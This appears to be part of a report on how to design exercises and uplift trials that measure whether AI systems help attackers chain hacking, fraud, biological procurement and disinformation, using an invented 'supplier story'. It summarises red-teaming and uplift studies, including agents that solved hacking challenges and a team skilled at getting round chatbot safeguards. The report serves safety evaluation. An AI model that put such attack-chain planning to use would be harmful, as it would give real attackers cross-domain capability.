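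Secrecy also caused difficulty, because NATO classified the CMX17 scenario, including the invented media reports, up to the level of secret. The EU therefore wrote a separate storyline that its member states could play in the first week. In the second week, when the two crises merged, only staff with security clearance could take part, and they had to work in secured rooms. The control cell kept the exercise going by simulating the member states, but national governments were absent from the EU side while the two organisations worked together.

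The organisers also restrict the results. According to the Council of the EU's *EU HEX ML 18 (PACE) Final Exercise Report (FER) on EU-NATO interaction* (2019), the report on EU-NATO cooperation in the 2018 exercise was meant for both organisations' staffs but was classified as restricted. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about whether the exercises improve anything. This secrecy may be reasonable when it protects real weaknesses from exposure, but if an AI developer did the same, the public would have to take its word for what its exercises found.

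Governments also negotiate over what goes into the scenarios. The Lithuania Tribune reported that Lithuania got elements of its energy security into CMX15, although the main crisis concerned two distant states outside NATO. The Turkish Directorate of Communications' *NATO Crisis Management Exercise to be held on March 13-18, 2025* called the scenario for CMX25 "generic". A generic scenario is easier for 32 countries to accept, and it may spare some of them an embarrassing test. But there is little public evidence of how often negotiation softens a scenario, and Lithuania's request seems to have made CMX15 more demanding.

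Organisers usually compromise by inventing the adversary. PACE17 used real geography and equipment with a fictional enemy, while CMX12 invented the geography too. The Hungarian government argued that the CMX12 scenario still let participants practise managing real dangers. That is plausible for decision-making procedures, but an invented country has no real newspapers or voters, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a particular lie would spread.

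### How much delay is a rumour worth?

The influence stage of the supplier story is the hardest to score. False news works only if people believe it and act on it, and in an exercise most of those people are imaginary. By comparison, it is fairly easy to tell whether an intruder has access to an account or a buyer has placed an order.

Evaluators should first decide what the false news has to achieve. In the supplier story, it has to delay the investigators past a certain date. Even a rumour that fools 10,000 strangers may not slow the investigation, but one dull message to the right duty officer might delay it by a day.

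The quickest way to score the stage is to ask experts. A press officer, a disinformation researcher and a few health officials could each privately estimate how many hours the investigation would lose. They should not know whether the player had the AI system. If their estimates range from one hour to 30, the evaluators should report the range, because an average would hide the disagreement. Experts may overrate polished writing, which language models produce easily.

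Evaluators can replace some of this guesswork with data by testing the posts on real readers. Suppose they recruit 400 people, show half of them the false posts and the other half ordinary local news, and ask whether they would call the health department. If 40 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second say yes, the posts seem to have raised the share by ten percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that increase runs from about one point to 19, and halving its width would take four times as many readers.

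Panels have other limitations. People paid to read a post will read it, whereas most would never see it in real life. The result may also come too late for a live exercise, and the evaluators have to tell the readers afterwards that the story was false.

With a fixed rule, every run gets the same treatment. For example, each false report that the health department cannot rule out from its own records might delay the investigators by two hours, up to a total of eight. The rule is easy to apply, and it lets organisers compare this year's model with next year's. But the two-hour figure is invented, and a model that writes many dull reports would beat one that writes a single convincing story, even if the story would do more harm. Players should not see the rule, because they may tailor their reports to it.

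An AI test could use the fixed rule to keep play moving, then collect better evidence afterwards. Evaluators could time real duty officers as they worked through a mix of false and routine reports without knowing which were which. This measures delay directly, without guessing how the public would react. Reader panels would still be useful if the plan depended on public panic, and experts could estimate how many people would see the posts. Software that simulates a public would be faster than a panel, but evaluators would first have to check its output against real people's reactions.

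Evaluators can score the third handoff without guessing what anyone believes. The order stage produces a delivery date and the name of the organisation likely to investigate. Evaluators can check whether the player aimed the false news at that organisation and timed it for that date, and whether the player or the model made the connection.

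## How can one measure whether an AI system carries a plan from one domain to the next?

Security researchers have long divided computer attacks into stages, so their methods are a good starting point for measuring handoffs. A widely used model, the Cyberattack Chain, has seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. But hacking is easier to measure than the supplier story because one kind of expert can judge the whole chain.

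### Stages, trees and checkpoints

Google DeepMind used the chain to decide what to test. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe the process:

1. The team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains.
2. It looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages that cost human attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise.
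3. With outside partners, it wrote 50 challenges aimed at those bottlenecks.
4. It ran a model on the challenges and compared its success rates across different skills and stages.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges. It solved 40 per cent of those about avoiding detection but only about 6 per cent of those about exploiting software flaws. Current models are far stronger, but breaking down results by stage is still useful because defenders can see which stages of an attack AI is making easier. However, many of the challenges involved a single machine or program. A model could do well on all of those and still be unable to use its results from one stage in the next.

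Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* addresses this more directly with attack trees. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it, with the conditions each one requires. In the supplier story, "pay for the order" could branch into diverting the supplier's money and spending savings. Diverting the money requires access to an account and a payee who can collect, while spending savings requires neither. Writing down these conditions lets evaluators notice when a model tries to move money it cannot yet access.

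Irregular tests models on single tasks, on one path through a tree, and on whole campaigns in which several paths are open and simulated employees may become suspicious. It reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reaches a similar conclusion. Failures that appear only when tasks are combined would normally make single-task tests overestimate the risk, but Irregular argues from these failures that such tests underestimate it.

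In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the company explains how it scores the difficulty of a scenario. Before testing any model, the scenario's authors rate each step from 0 to 10 on five skills, such as reconnaissance and social engineering. They also give the whole scenario a single rating for orchestration, which means planning the operation and holding it together. Each point represents a roughly exponential rise in difficulty, so the ratings combine like this:

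Step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

Scenario score = orchestration ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The c's are the five skill ratings for a step, and the s's are the scores of the n steps. The hardest item contributes the most to the score. For example, a step with a rating of 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2. Irregular tried the method on a ten-step scenario based on a Russian espionage group. The scenario scored 5.4, and its orchestration rating of 4.2 accounted for 0.84 of that.

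Irregular suggests that the score can also estimate uplift, because a model that completes an expert-level step makes expert-level skill available to its user. But a novice may not know how to get that performance out of the model. The method also covers only hacking, and a single orchestration rating can't show which handoff is hard. For a joint exercise, a hacker and a fraud investigator could rate the first handoff together, and other pairs could rate the rest.

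Evaluators can also give partial credit for reaching milestones. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes dividing each hacking challenge into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as recovering a password, and adding up the ones an agent passes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, has about 27 checkpoints per task. Its graders check only the final state of the computer, so an agent can work in any order.

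Partial credit distinguishes a plan that nearly succeeded from one that never came close, but like the weighted totals in Locked Shields, it can make a failed plan look nearly successful. *RangeFactory* (2026) avoids this by counting objectives in sequence, so an agent gets credit for a two-stage attack only if it reaches the first two objectives in order. In the supplier story, evaluators could record the last handoff each player completed.

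### The handoff ratio

Take the first three stages of the supplier story: the intrusion, the diverted funds and the order. Evaluators first test each stage by itself and supply the correct inputs. A player starts the fraud stage with working access to the right account, for example, whether or not anyone has broken in. Suppose players complete each stage 80 per cent of the time. If the handoffs cost nothing and the stages are independent, the expected success rate for the whole plan is

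E = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The evaluators then run the same three stages end to end and supply nothing. Suppose 20 per cent of these complete runs succeed, so C = 0.20. The handoff ratio is

C ÷ E = 0.20 ÷ 0.512 ≈ 0.39

Only about 39 per cent of the expected successes survive the two handoffs. If the handoffs are equally difficult, about 63 per cent of the plans that reach each one get through it, because 0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.39. In this example, each handoff is more likely to stop the plan than any single stage.

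Estimating the ratio precisely takes many runs. If 8 of 40 complete runs succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for C is about 10 to 35 per cent. Even if the evaluators knew E exactly, the ratio could be from about 0.2 to 0.7.

The assumption that the two handoffs are equally difficult is also only a guess. To check it, evaluators can run the intrusion and the fraud together, leaving out the order stage. The expected success rate for those two stages is 0.64. If 32 per cent of the shorter runs succeed, half of the plans survive the first handoff, and about 78 per cent must survive the second to give the overall ratio of 0.39.

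Evaluators will also want to know why a handoff failed. *X-LocVul* (2026), a study of AI tools that find flaws in computer code, distinguishes failures in producing a result, passing it on and using it. Applied to the supplier story, these become:

| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier stage produces a bad result | The intruder picks an account that cannot approve payments | Compare the result with the control cell's answer |
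| Something gets lost on the way | The intruder suspects that the account is frozen, but the model's summary omits this | Restore the missing information and repeat the next stage |
| The next stage misuses a good result | The player has the right account but exceeds its payment limit | Supply the correct input and see whether the player still fails |

### When the stages are not independent

Multiplying the stage rates is correct only if success at one stage is independent of success at another. Suppose half the players can do everything and the other half can do nothing. Each stage then has a 50 per cent success rate, so E for two stages is 0.25. With a perfect handoff, half the players complete the plan and the ratio C/E is 2. If the handoff stops half of the able players, C falls to 0.25 and the ratio is 1, so the evaluators would wrongly conclude that the handoff had no effect.

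Success rates on separate tasks can underpredict how often models complete a chain of them. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. Multiplying the models' success rates on the separate tasks predicted that they would complete 41 per cent of the longest chains. They completed 74 per cent, about 1.8 times as many, after the researchers excluded two groups of chains that included many no model could pass. The gap arose partly because the graders did not recheck every intermediate task. It also likely arose because a model that can handle one task in a simulated system can usually handle the next. Competence may be less consistent across domains such as banking and biology, but evaluators should not assume that success in one is independent of success in the other.

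In most of the failed runs on those longest chains, the model did the work correctly and then delivered a faulty answer. This resembles a failed handoff to the person who asked for the work. But nearly all of these failures came from two of the simulated systems, so they may be due more to those tasks than to a weakness of models in general.

Mistakes also cause further mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that, in software engineering, agents got 3 per cent of steps wrong after a correct step but 40 per cent after a wrong one. Testing each stage with correct inputs leaves out these inherited errors, which can make E too optimistic. Recovery has the opposite effect. A player who notices during the fraud stage that the account is useless can go back and find another, which a test of the fraud stage alone doesn't allow. *Analyzing Probabilistic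 Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that a method that multiplies success rates from prepared starting points underestimated the true rate on many tasks.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that the evidence has not confirmed. Evaluators can get a better baseline by giving the same players every stage test and counting the share who pass all of them. In the example with able and hopeless players, this gives an E of 0.5 instead of 0.25. If C is 0.25, the ratio is then 0.5, which is the true loss at the handoff. The players should attempt the complete run first, because the stage tests would reveal its answers. The stage tests also need new details so that the complete run doesn't reveal their answers, though players may still do better on them because of practice.

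The ratio is useless when nobody passes the stage tests, because E is then zero. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what evaluators can conclude when every attempt fails. They take a published test in which an agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent. At 97.5 per cent confidence, the number is at least 169 if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only 10 if the attacker keeps all earlier progress.

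The rules of the supplier story would therefore matter a great deal. A rejected payment might use up one of the attacker's attempts, while an alarm that closes the intruder's access would force the attacker to start again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that success rates from prepared starting points are at least as high as those from the positions an attacker would actually reach. Their method doesn't test this assumption, so evaluators would still need some end-to-end runs.

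### A biologist with a model against a team without one

A low handoff ratio shows that handoffs are hard, and a high one may show that they are easy for everyone. Neither shows whether the AI system is bridging, which requires a comparison with people who lack it. Evaluators could compare three groups, or arms:

| Arm | Players | AI system | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with AI | One biologist | Yes | 30% |
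| Specialist alone | One biologist | No | 10% |
| Mixed team | A hacker, a fraud specialist, a biologist and a propagandist | No | 50% |

Ideally, each biologist would play the same scenario with and without the system, but she would know the story the second time. Each biologist could instead play two scenarios of similar difficulty, one with the system and one without, in random order. Otherwise, the evaluators can randomly assign comparable biologists to play with or without the system.

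In this example, including the missing colleagues adds 40 percentage points, and the AI system adds 20, or half as much. If the mixed team did no better than the biologist alone, the scenario would be a bad test of bridging, because it might not need several domains or might be too hard for anyone.

Some of the 20 points could still come from help within a stage. For instance, the system might write a better order form without helping the biologist obtain the money. Evaluators can isolate the handoffs by giving every player the correct result of one stage and asking for whatever the next stage needs. A specialist from the next domain then tries to complete that stage using only what the player wrote. The first handoff has worked if the fraud specialist can divert the money using the biologist's notes on the supplier's accounts.

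Every player should receive the correct result of the earlier stage, including those who would have failed it. Otherwise, the biologists who reach the third handoff without AI will be unusually capable, and comparing them with the larger group that gets there with AI will understate the system's contribution.

A mixed team also has four times as many people as a lone specialist. Evaluators could give the lone specialists more time, or add an arm of four biologists without AI to measure how much the extra labour helps.

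It is hard to keep the comparison groups from using AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some suggested restricting laptops, blocking websites, or letting participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty so that researchers could exclude their data. The interviewees also warned that a company may update its model during a study, and that people differ widely in how well they use AI. Evaluators can ask the company for a fixed version of the model and train all participants beforehand.

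Participants also know whether they have an AI system, which may affect how hard they try. In the RAND hacking study, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of an attack chain. They suggest that AI access gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. A model could therefore raise the success rate of a complete plan just by getting people started. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. In a bridging test, evaluators should record refusals at each handoff, since a model that refuses to help might still be able to.

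### Eighty-two teams in each arm

Suppose evaluators want to tell a success rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference when none exists, and they want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard formula for two equal groups gives the number of runs needed in each:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 82

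The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent error rate, the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power, and the 0.3 is the average of the two success rates. Each arm therefore needs about 82 teams, counting a lone specialist as a team of one. With four people in each mixed team, the three arms need 82 + 82 + 328 = 492 people. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had 110 people.

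Smaller effects take many more teams to detect. Telling 20 per cent from 30 per cent takes about 294 teams in each arm. Making two comparisons also increases the risk of a false positive, and a simple correction for this raises the number of teams needed to detect the larger effect from 82 to 99 in each arm. Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants and observed an 18-point gain among novices on their easiest attack chain, but they still described the evidence as limited.

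Evaluators could save money by using fewer mixed teams, since that arm is mainly there to check that the scenario is possible and that it needs several specialists. Using twenty teams would reduce the total to 244 people. If ten of the teams succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 30 and 70 per cent. This would show that the plan can work, but the range is too wide to estimate what share of the gap the AI system closes.

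AI agents are much cheaper to test than people. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the RAND study to agents running on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had almost never finished the harder ones, even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot.

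At that price, evaluators could easily afford 82 runs of an agent, but the runs may not be independent. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the target system. The control cell should therefore restore every account, message and file before each run. Even then, 82 runs of the supplier story only measure how well the agent does at that story, so evaluators also need different scenarios to learn about handoffs in general.

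### Who judges a handoff, and whose idea was it?

The third handoff is fairly easy to grade, but the others require more judgement. One expert from each side of the handoff should grade it separately, without knowing which arm the player was in. The hacker can judge whether the account details are accurate, and the fraud specialist whether they are useful.

Simple percentages exaggerate how well graders agree. Suppose two graders judge 100 handoffs, agree on 80, and each pass 70. They would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

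κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

That is a little over half, which is too low for a result that could decide whether a company releases a model. The graders should practise on trial runs and rewrite any criterion they keep disagreeing about. Specific checklists may help too. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites a test of web agents in which graders using detailed checklists agreed with human judgement more closely than graders who judged each run as a whole.

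If a language model does some of the grading, evaluators need to check it too. *OSWorld 2.0* accepted an AI grader only after it had correctly judged examples of good work and of mistakes that looked like good work. Wan and colleagues tested their automatic graders on an empty answer, a correct one and a sabotaged one, but a reviewer still found six ways to fool the finished system. In the supplier story, a useful test case would be a genuine account number with the wrong owner's name.

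Evaluators also need to log where each idea came from. If the biologist asks the model what to look for in the supplier's network and its output includes finding out who approves payments, the model has supplied the connection to the fraud stage. If she asks how to find the person who approves payments, she has made the connection herself. The log therefore needs the exact wording of her questions and should include her web searches and notes.

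Evaluators can make the log clearer by having players write down what they think the next stage requires before they consult the model. Writing it down may give them the idea, so evaluators should ask only some of the players and check whether their results differ from the others'. The exercise includes an arm without AI because no log can show whether the biologist would have thought of the accounts an hour later without help.

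Wan and colleagues trace information by planting a distinctive value that an agent can obtain only by taking the correct route, then checking whether it appears in the final work. The control cell could similarly give the supplier's account a new reference number for every run. If that number appears in the payment for the order, the money came from the account and the player did not guess or invent a successful transfer.

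### When the harmless version is too easy

Stand-ins may be easier or harder to deal with than the things they replace. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed asked who would care about uplift in an unrealistic laboratory environment. Another pointed out that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others.

The handoff ratio partly corrects for this problem. If a lenient mock seller doubles the success rate of the order stage, both E and C double and the ratio stays the same. But the correction fails if the stand-in changes the handoff itself. A real seller might refuse a payment from an account whose owner has no connection to the buyer. If the mock seller accepts any payment, the player never has to get around that refusal, and the second handoff looks easier than it is.

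Organisers can ask people who do the real task to help compare it with the stand-in. Staff who vet customers for a real seller could review the mock orders mixed with anonymous records of past orders. If they question 30 per cent of comparable first orders and the mock seller questions only 5 per cent, the organisers should make the mock seller stricter.

The briefing can make a scenario too easy as well. In *RangeFactory*, the best-performing model, Kimi-K3, completed 15 per cent of three-stage attacks when given the least information about the task and 56 per cent when given the most. If the organisers tell a biologist that the plan consists of an intrusion, a fraud, an order and a rumour, they have already done part of the bridging between domains for her. In an end-to-end run, they should tell her only the goal and what she starts with.

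## Can experts stand in for attackers who lack knowledge of several domains?

Real attackers will not volunteer for a test of bridging. According to Paskov and colleagues, researchers therefore recruit substitutes, such as students, professionals or experts in the field, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. A joint exercise already includes several experts, so organisers may be tempted to ask one of them to act like a beginner.

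Suppose a fraud specialist plays the attacker in the supplier story and tries to ignore what she knows. The intrusion has produced a list of twelve accounts, but she asks the AI system about only two of them because she can see that the rest cannot send money. She does not notice that she has done part of the first handoff herself. When the model gets a payment limit wrong, she corrects it.

The expert may also do worse than a beginner. She might never think of just asking the supplier's staff a question, because she knows they are trained to guard against that. A beginner might ask anyway and reach an employee who missed the training.

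### Success and uplift can mislead in opposite directions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts complete a stage 60 per cent of the time without a model and 70 per cent with one, while novices go from 5 per cent to 30 per cent. If the attackers are novices, organisers who tested only experts would overestimate the attackers' chance of success with the model (70 per cent instead of 30) and underestimate the uplift the model gives them (10 percentage points instead of 25).

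The 18-point gain among novices in RAND's hacking trial fits this pattern. Aguirre and colleagues saw a 5-point gain among participants with technical backgrounds on the same attack chain. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day hacking competition. Experienced teams gained a good deal from the agents and less-skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The teams may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*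 (2026), an analysis of 2,299 chat messages from another contest, offers a plausible explanation. Many teams ended up handing whole tasks to the AI, and whether this helped depended strongly on their expertise. Skilled players wrote better prompts with more technical detail.

Organisers therefore cannot take an expert's result and apply a standard discount to get a novice's.

### Fifteen teams with chatbots from 2023

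*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) describes a red-team study that relied mostly on people with relevant experience. Twelve teams, called red cells, each had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Each cell had three researchers, who could each spend up to 80 hours on the plan. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. In each of four fictional scenarios, one cell had only the internet and two also had a chatbot from summer 2023.

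Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. RAND then combined the two scores:

Viability = √(biological score × operational score)

One cell scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average. The viability formula suits a multi-domain plan better than the weighted total in Locked Shields, because one very weak part lowers the overall score more. The cell's members had also based their operational plan on wrong assumptions about the biology, which shows how a mistake can carry across a handoff between domains.

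Red cells with a chatbot wrote plans that scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for cells without one. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.64). RAND also added three cells with unusual members to the third scenario.

| Cells in the third scenario | Members' experience | Chatbot | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red cell | Mixed | No | 3.57 |
| Two red cells | Mixed | Yes | 2.37 and 3.24 |
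| Two crimson cells | Operations, but little biology or use of language models | Yes | 2.12 and 1.25 |
| One black cell | Language models, but not biology or operations | Yes | 5.24 |

The crimson cells did badly, as one would expect if experts overstate what novices can do. But the black cell, which also lacked biologists, wrote the highest-scoring of the 15 plans. Mouton and colleagues found that its members' skill at getting round a chatbot's safeguards had not helped. The cell's members had read the scientific literature carefully and understood it.

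The black cell's score is probably too high. Only four experts assessed its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion. The other plans lost more than half a point on average after that discussion. With the same deduction, the black cell's plan would still have scored highest in its scenario.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot. However, the study cannot show how much the chatbots helped people without biology experience, because every crimson and black cell had one. Its finding of no uplift is out of date, since one of the chatbots refused many detailed questions and current models are far more capable, but its lesson about choosing players still applies.

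### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Studies can recruit real novices instead of asking experts to pretend they lack knowledge. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

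The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The models still seemed to help people get further, because a larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success slightly less likely or considerably more likely.

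This result was modest given how well the models had done on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Hong and colleagues suggest that experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, while novices may not be able to do either. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Participants with access to models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

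The trial also tested how well experts can predict what novices will do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12 per cent completion without the models and 27 per cent with them. Both figures were too high, and the trial did not find the predicted gain of 15 points.

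The trial's designers made the opposite mistake about cell culture (keeping living cells healthy over several weeks). They expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the internet-only group managed it. An expert playing a beginner has to guess how hard each step would be for a beginner, and may give up at one that real beginners would get past.

An expert playing a novice may also reject good advice from a model that a real novice would follow. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based biology problems with models from the same period. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a virology test, novices with the models scored 27.7 per cent and experts without them scored 22.2 per cent, though the experts had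 at most half an hour per question. The best models alone often beat novices using models, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

### When an agent does the hacking

Newer models can make the player's own skill less important. Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved all of RAND's hacking challenges. The human participants had used older chatbots such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Sperisen and colleagues put no meaningful hacking knowledge into their prompts to Claude Code and intervened only a little, to deal with stalled processes.

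If an agent can do the intrusion, it matters less whether its user is a hacker or a biologist. But no novices took part in the comparison. RAND's researchers already knew the challenges and deliberately kept their prompts simple. Their results show what a novice could achieve, but not how many novices would manage to set up the agent and keep it running. The challenges also had no active defenders and specified what the attacker should look for, whereas the player in the supplier story has to realise that the intrusion should reveal who approves payments.

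Biology may change more slowly because someone still has to do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer of the errors that held back their participants. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents make specialised biological AI tools easier for novices to use and help experts test many more designs. The 2025 trial is therefore poor evidence that current models would give novices little help, although hands-on lab practice probably still matters.

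### Recruiting real novices

Organisers who want to avoid the biases of expert players can recruit novices, as Hong and colleagues did. This gives the most direct evidence about beginners, but they may fail so often that organisers learn little from the test. Their laboratory trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few participants completed the core tasks. A novice in all four domains of the supplier story might never finish the intrusion, and the organisers would then learn nothing about the later handoffs unless they supplied the intrusion's results themselves.

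Novices may also need practice with AI. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of learning to use it. Training novices for an exercise, however, would mean teaching outsiders to get the most from a model and then guiding them through a plan that crosses several domains.

Beginners could be useful earlier, when organisers are choosing the joint scenario. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight hacking tasks around what a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt. Organisers could similarly ask a few beginners how they would approach the goal, and include a route that the specialists had dismissed.

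### Writing the attacker down

If experts have to play novices, organisers can at least specify what the fictional attacker knows and owns. Developers often leave this vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a coding-AI company, describes one attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a $1 million computing budget. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor", while Cohere and Nvidia do not describe attackers. Two companies could therefore report uplift for quite different attackers without anyone noticing.

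Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, most with five levels. The taxonomy covers hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and has a single entry for prior knowledge. A joint exercise would need a separate knowledge entry for each domain, including finance and influence operations. Here is one possible profile for the supplier story.

| Attribute | Level | Rule for the player |
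|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Use the AI system only through its ordinary interface |
| Knowledge of biology | Educated | Use what a biology graduate would know |
| Knowledge of hacking, finance and influence operations | Uninformed | Get every fact from the model or the web, and log the source |
| Organisation | Siloed | Work alone |
| Infrastructure | General | Use a home computer and public websites |
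| Money | Under $1,000 | Do not pay for the order from savings |
| Time | One week to one month | Finish before the fictional month ends |

A specialist can check the log for moves with no source. If the fraud specialist ignores ten of the twelve accounts without first looking anything up, the assessor can record that she used her own knowledge, then repeat the handoff with another player. Knowledge that shapes her questions is harder to catch. She can ask the model about payment limits and honestly log its answer, but a real beginner would not have known that such limits existed.

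It is also unclear which attributes deserve the most attention. When Anthropic analysed how people misuse its models for hacking, it found that less sophisticated attackers could now work through every stage of a cyberattack, which used to require great skill. The techniques that people requested were a better guide to who posed the highest risk. That finding concerns hacking, so it doesn't show that ignorance of banking or biology no longer matters. Organisers could change one row of the profile at a time and see whether the results change.

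The wording of a profile may also affect the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions, such as length and how precisely they named the harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model. That model made 22,500 attempts across five target models, and another model judged whether each attempt had produced usable harmful content.

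| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

A typical change in the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as a change in the model under attack (1.31).

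The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker, because these were part of the five original texts and something else in those texts could explain the differences. The attackers were also software, and people may react differently. Still, organisers should give everyone the same instructions, whether or not they have the AI system, and publish the instructions or at least a description of them. They should be particularly careful with examples, because a sample attack in which stolen money pays for an order might improve a player's performance but would also give away the second handoff.

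### Asking software to play the novice

A software persona is a language model instructed to behave like a particular kind of person, such as a biologist who knows nothing about banking. Organisers can cheaply run a persona hundreds of times, changing one attribute of the profile each time. But the model still has its knowledge of banking, and nobody can easily check whether it has used that knowledge to choose a question.

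For now, personas seem most useful for rehearsals. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using AI agents in pilot studies to expose badly designed tasks and unintended shortcuts. If a persona gets the mock bank to release money by leaving a field blank, the organisers can fix the form before people take part. Paskov and colleagues warn that agents may not behave like human participants, so a persona's success rate is a poor estimate of a novice's.

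### Swapping the specialists

The specialists in a joint exercise already lack knowledge of several domains. The biologist may know nothing about bank fraud, and the hacker may never have ordered laboratory materials. Organisers can give each of them a task outside their own field, so that they don't have to feign ignorance. Every handoff in the supplier story joins two domains, so the two specialists from other fields can attempt it and the two who know those domains can grade it.

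| Handoff | Players | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to diverted funds | Biologist, influence specialist | Hacker, fraud specialist |
| Diverted funds to order | Hacker, influence specialist | Fraud specialist, biologist |
| Order to false news | Hacker, fraud specialist | Biologist, influence specialist |

At each handoff, one player could use the AI system while the other works without it. The biologist would ask about the supplier's accounts as a real outsider, and she would probably miss a wrong payment limit. The hacker and the fraud specialist could then judge her notes without imagining what an outsider might write. The organisers would also avoid showing a dangerous plan to untrained members of the public.

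Experts working outside their own field also resemble an important kind of attacker, someone who understands one field and needs help with the others. Bridging fields matters most for this attacker. A complete novice may need so much help within each stage that the handoffs between stages hardly matter.

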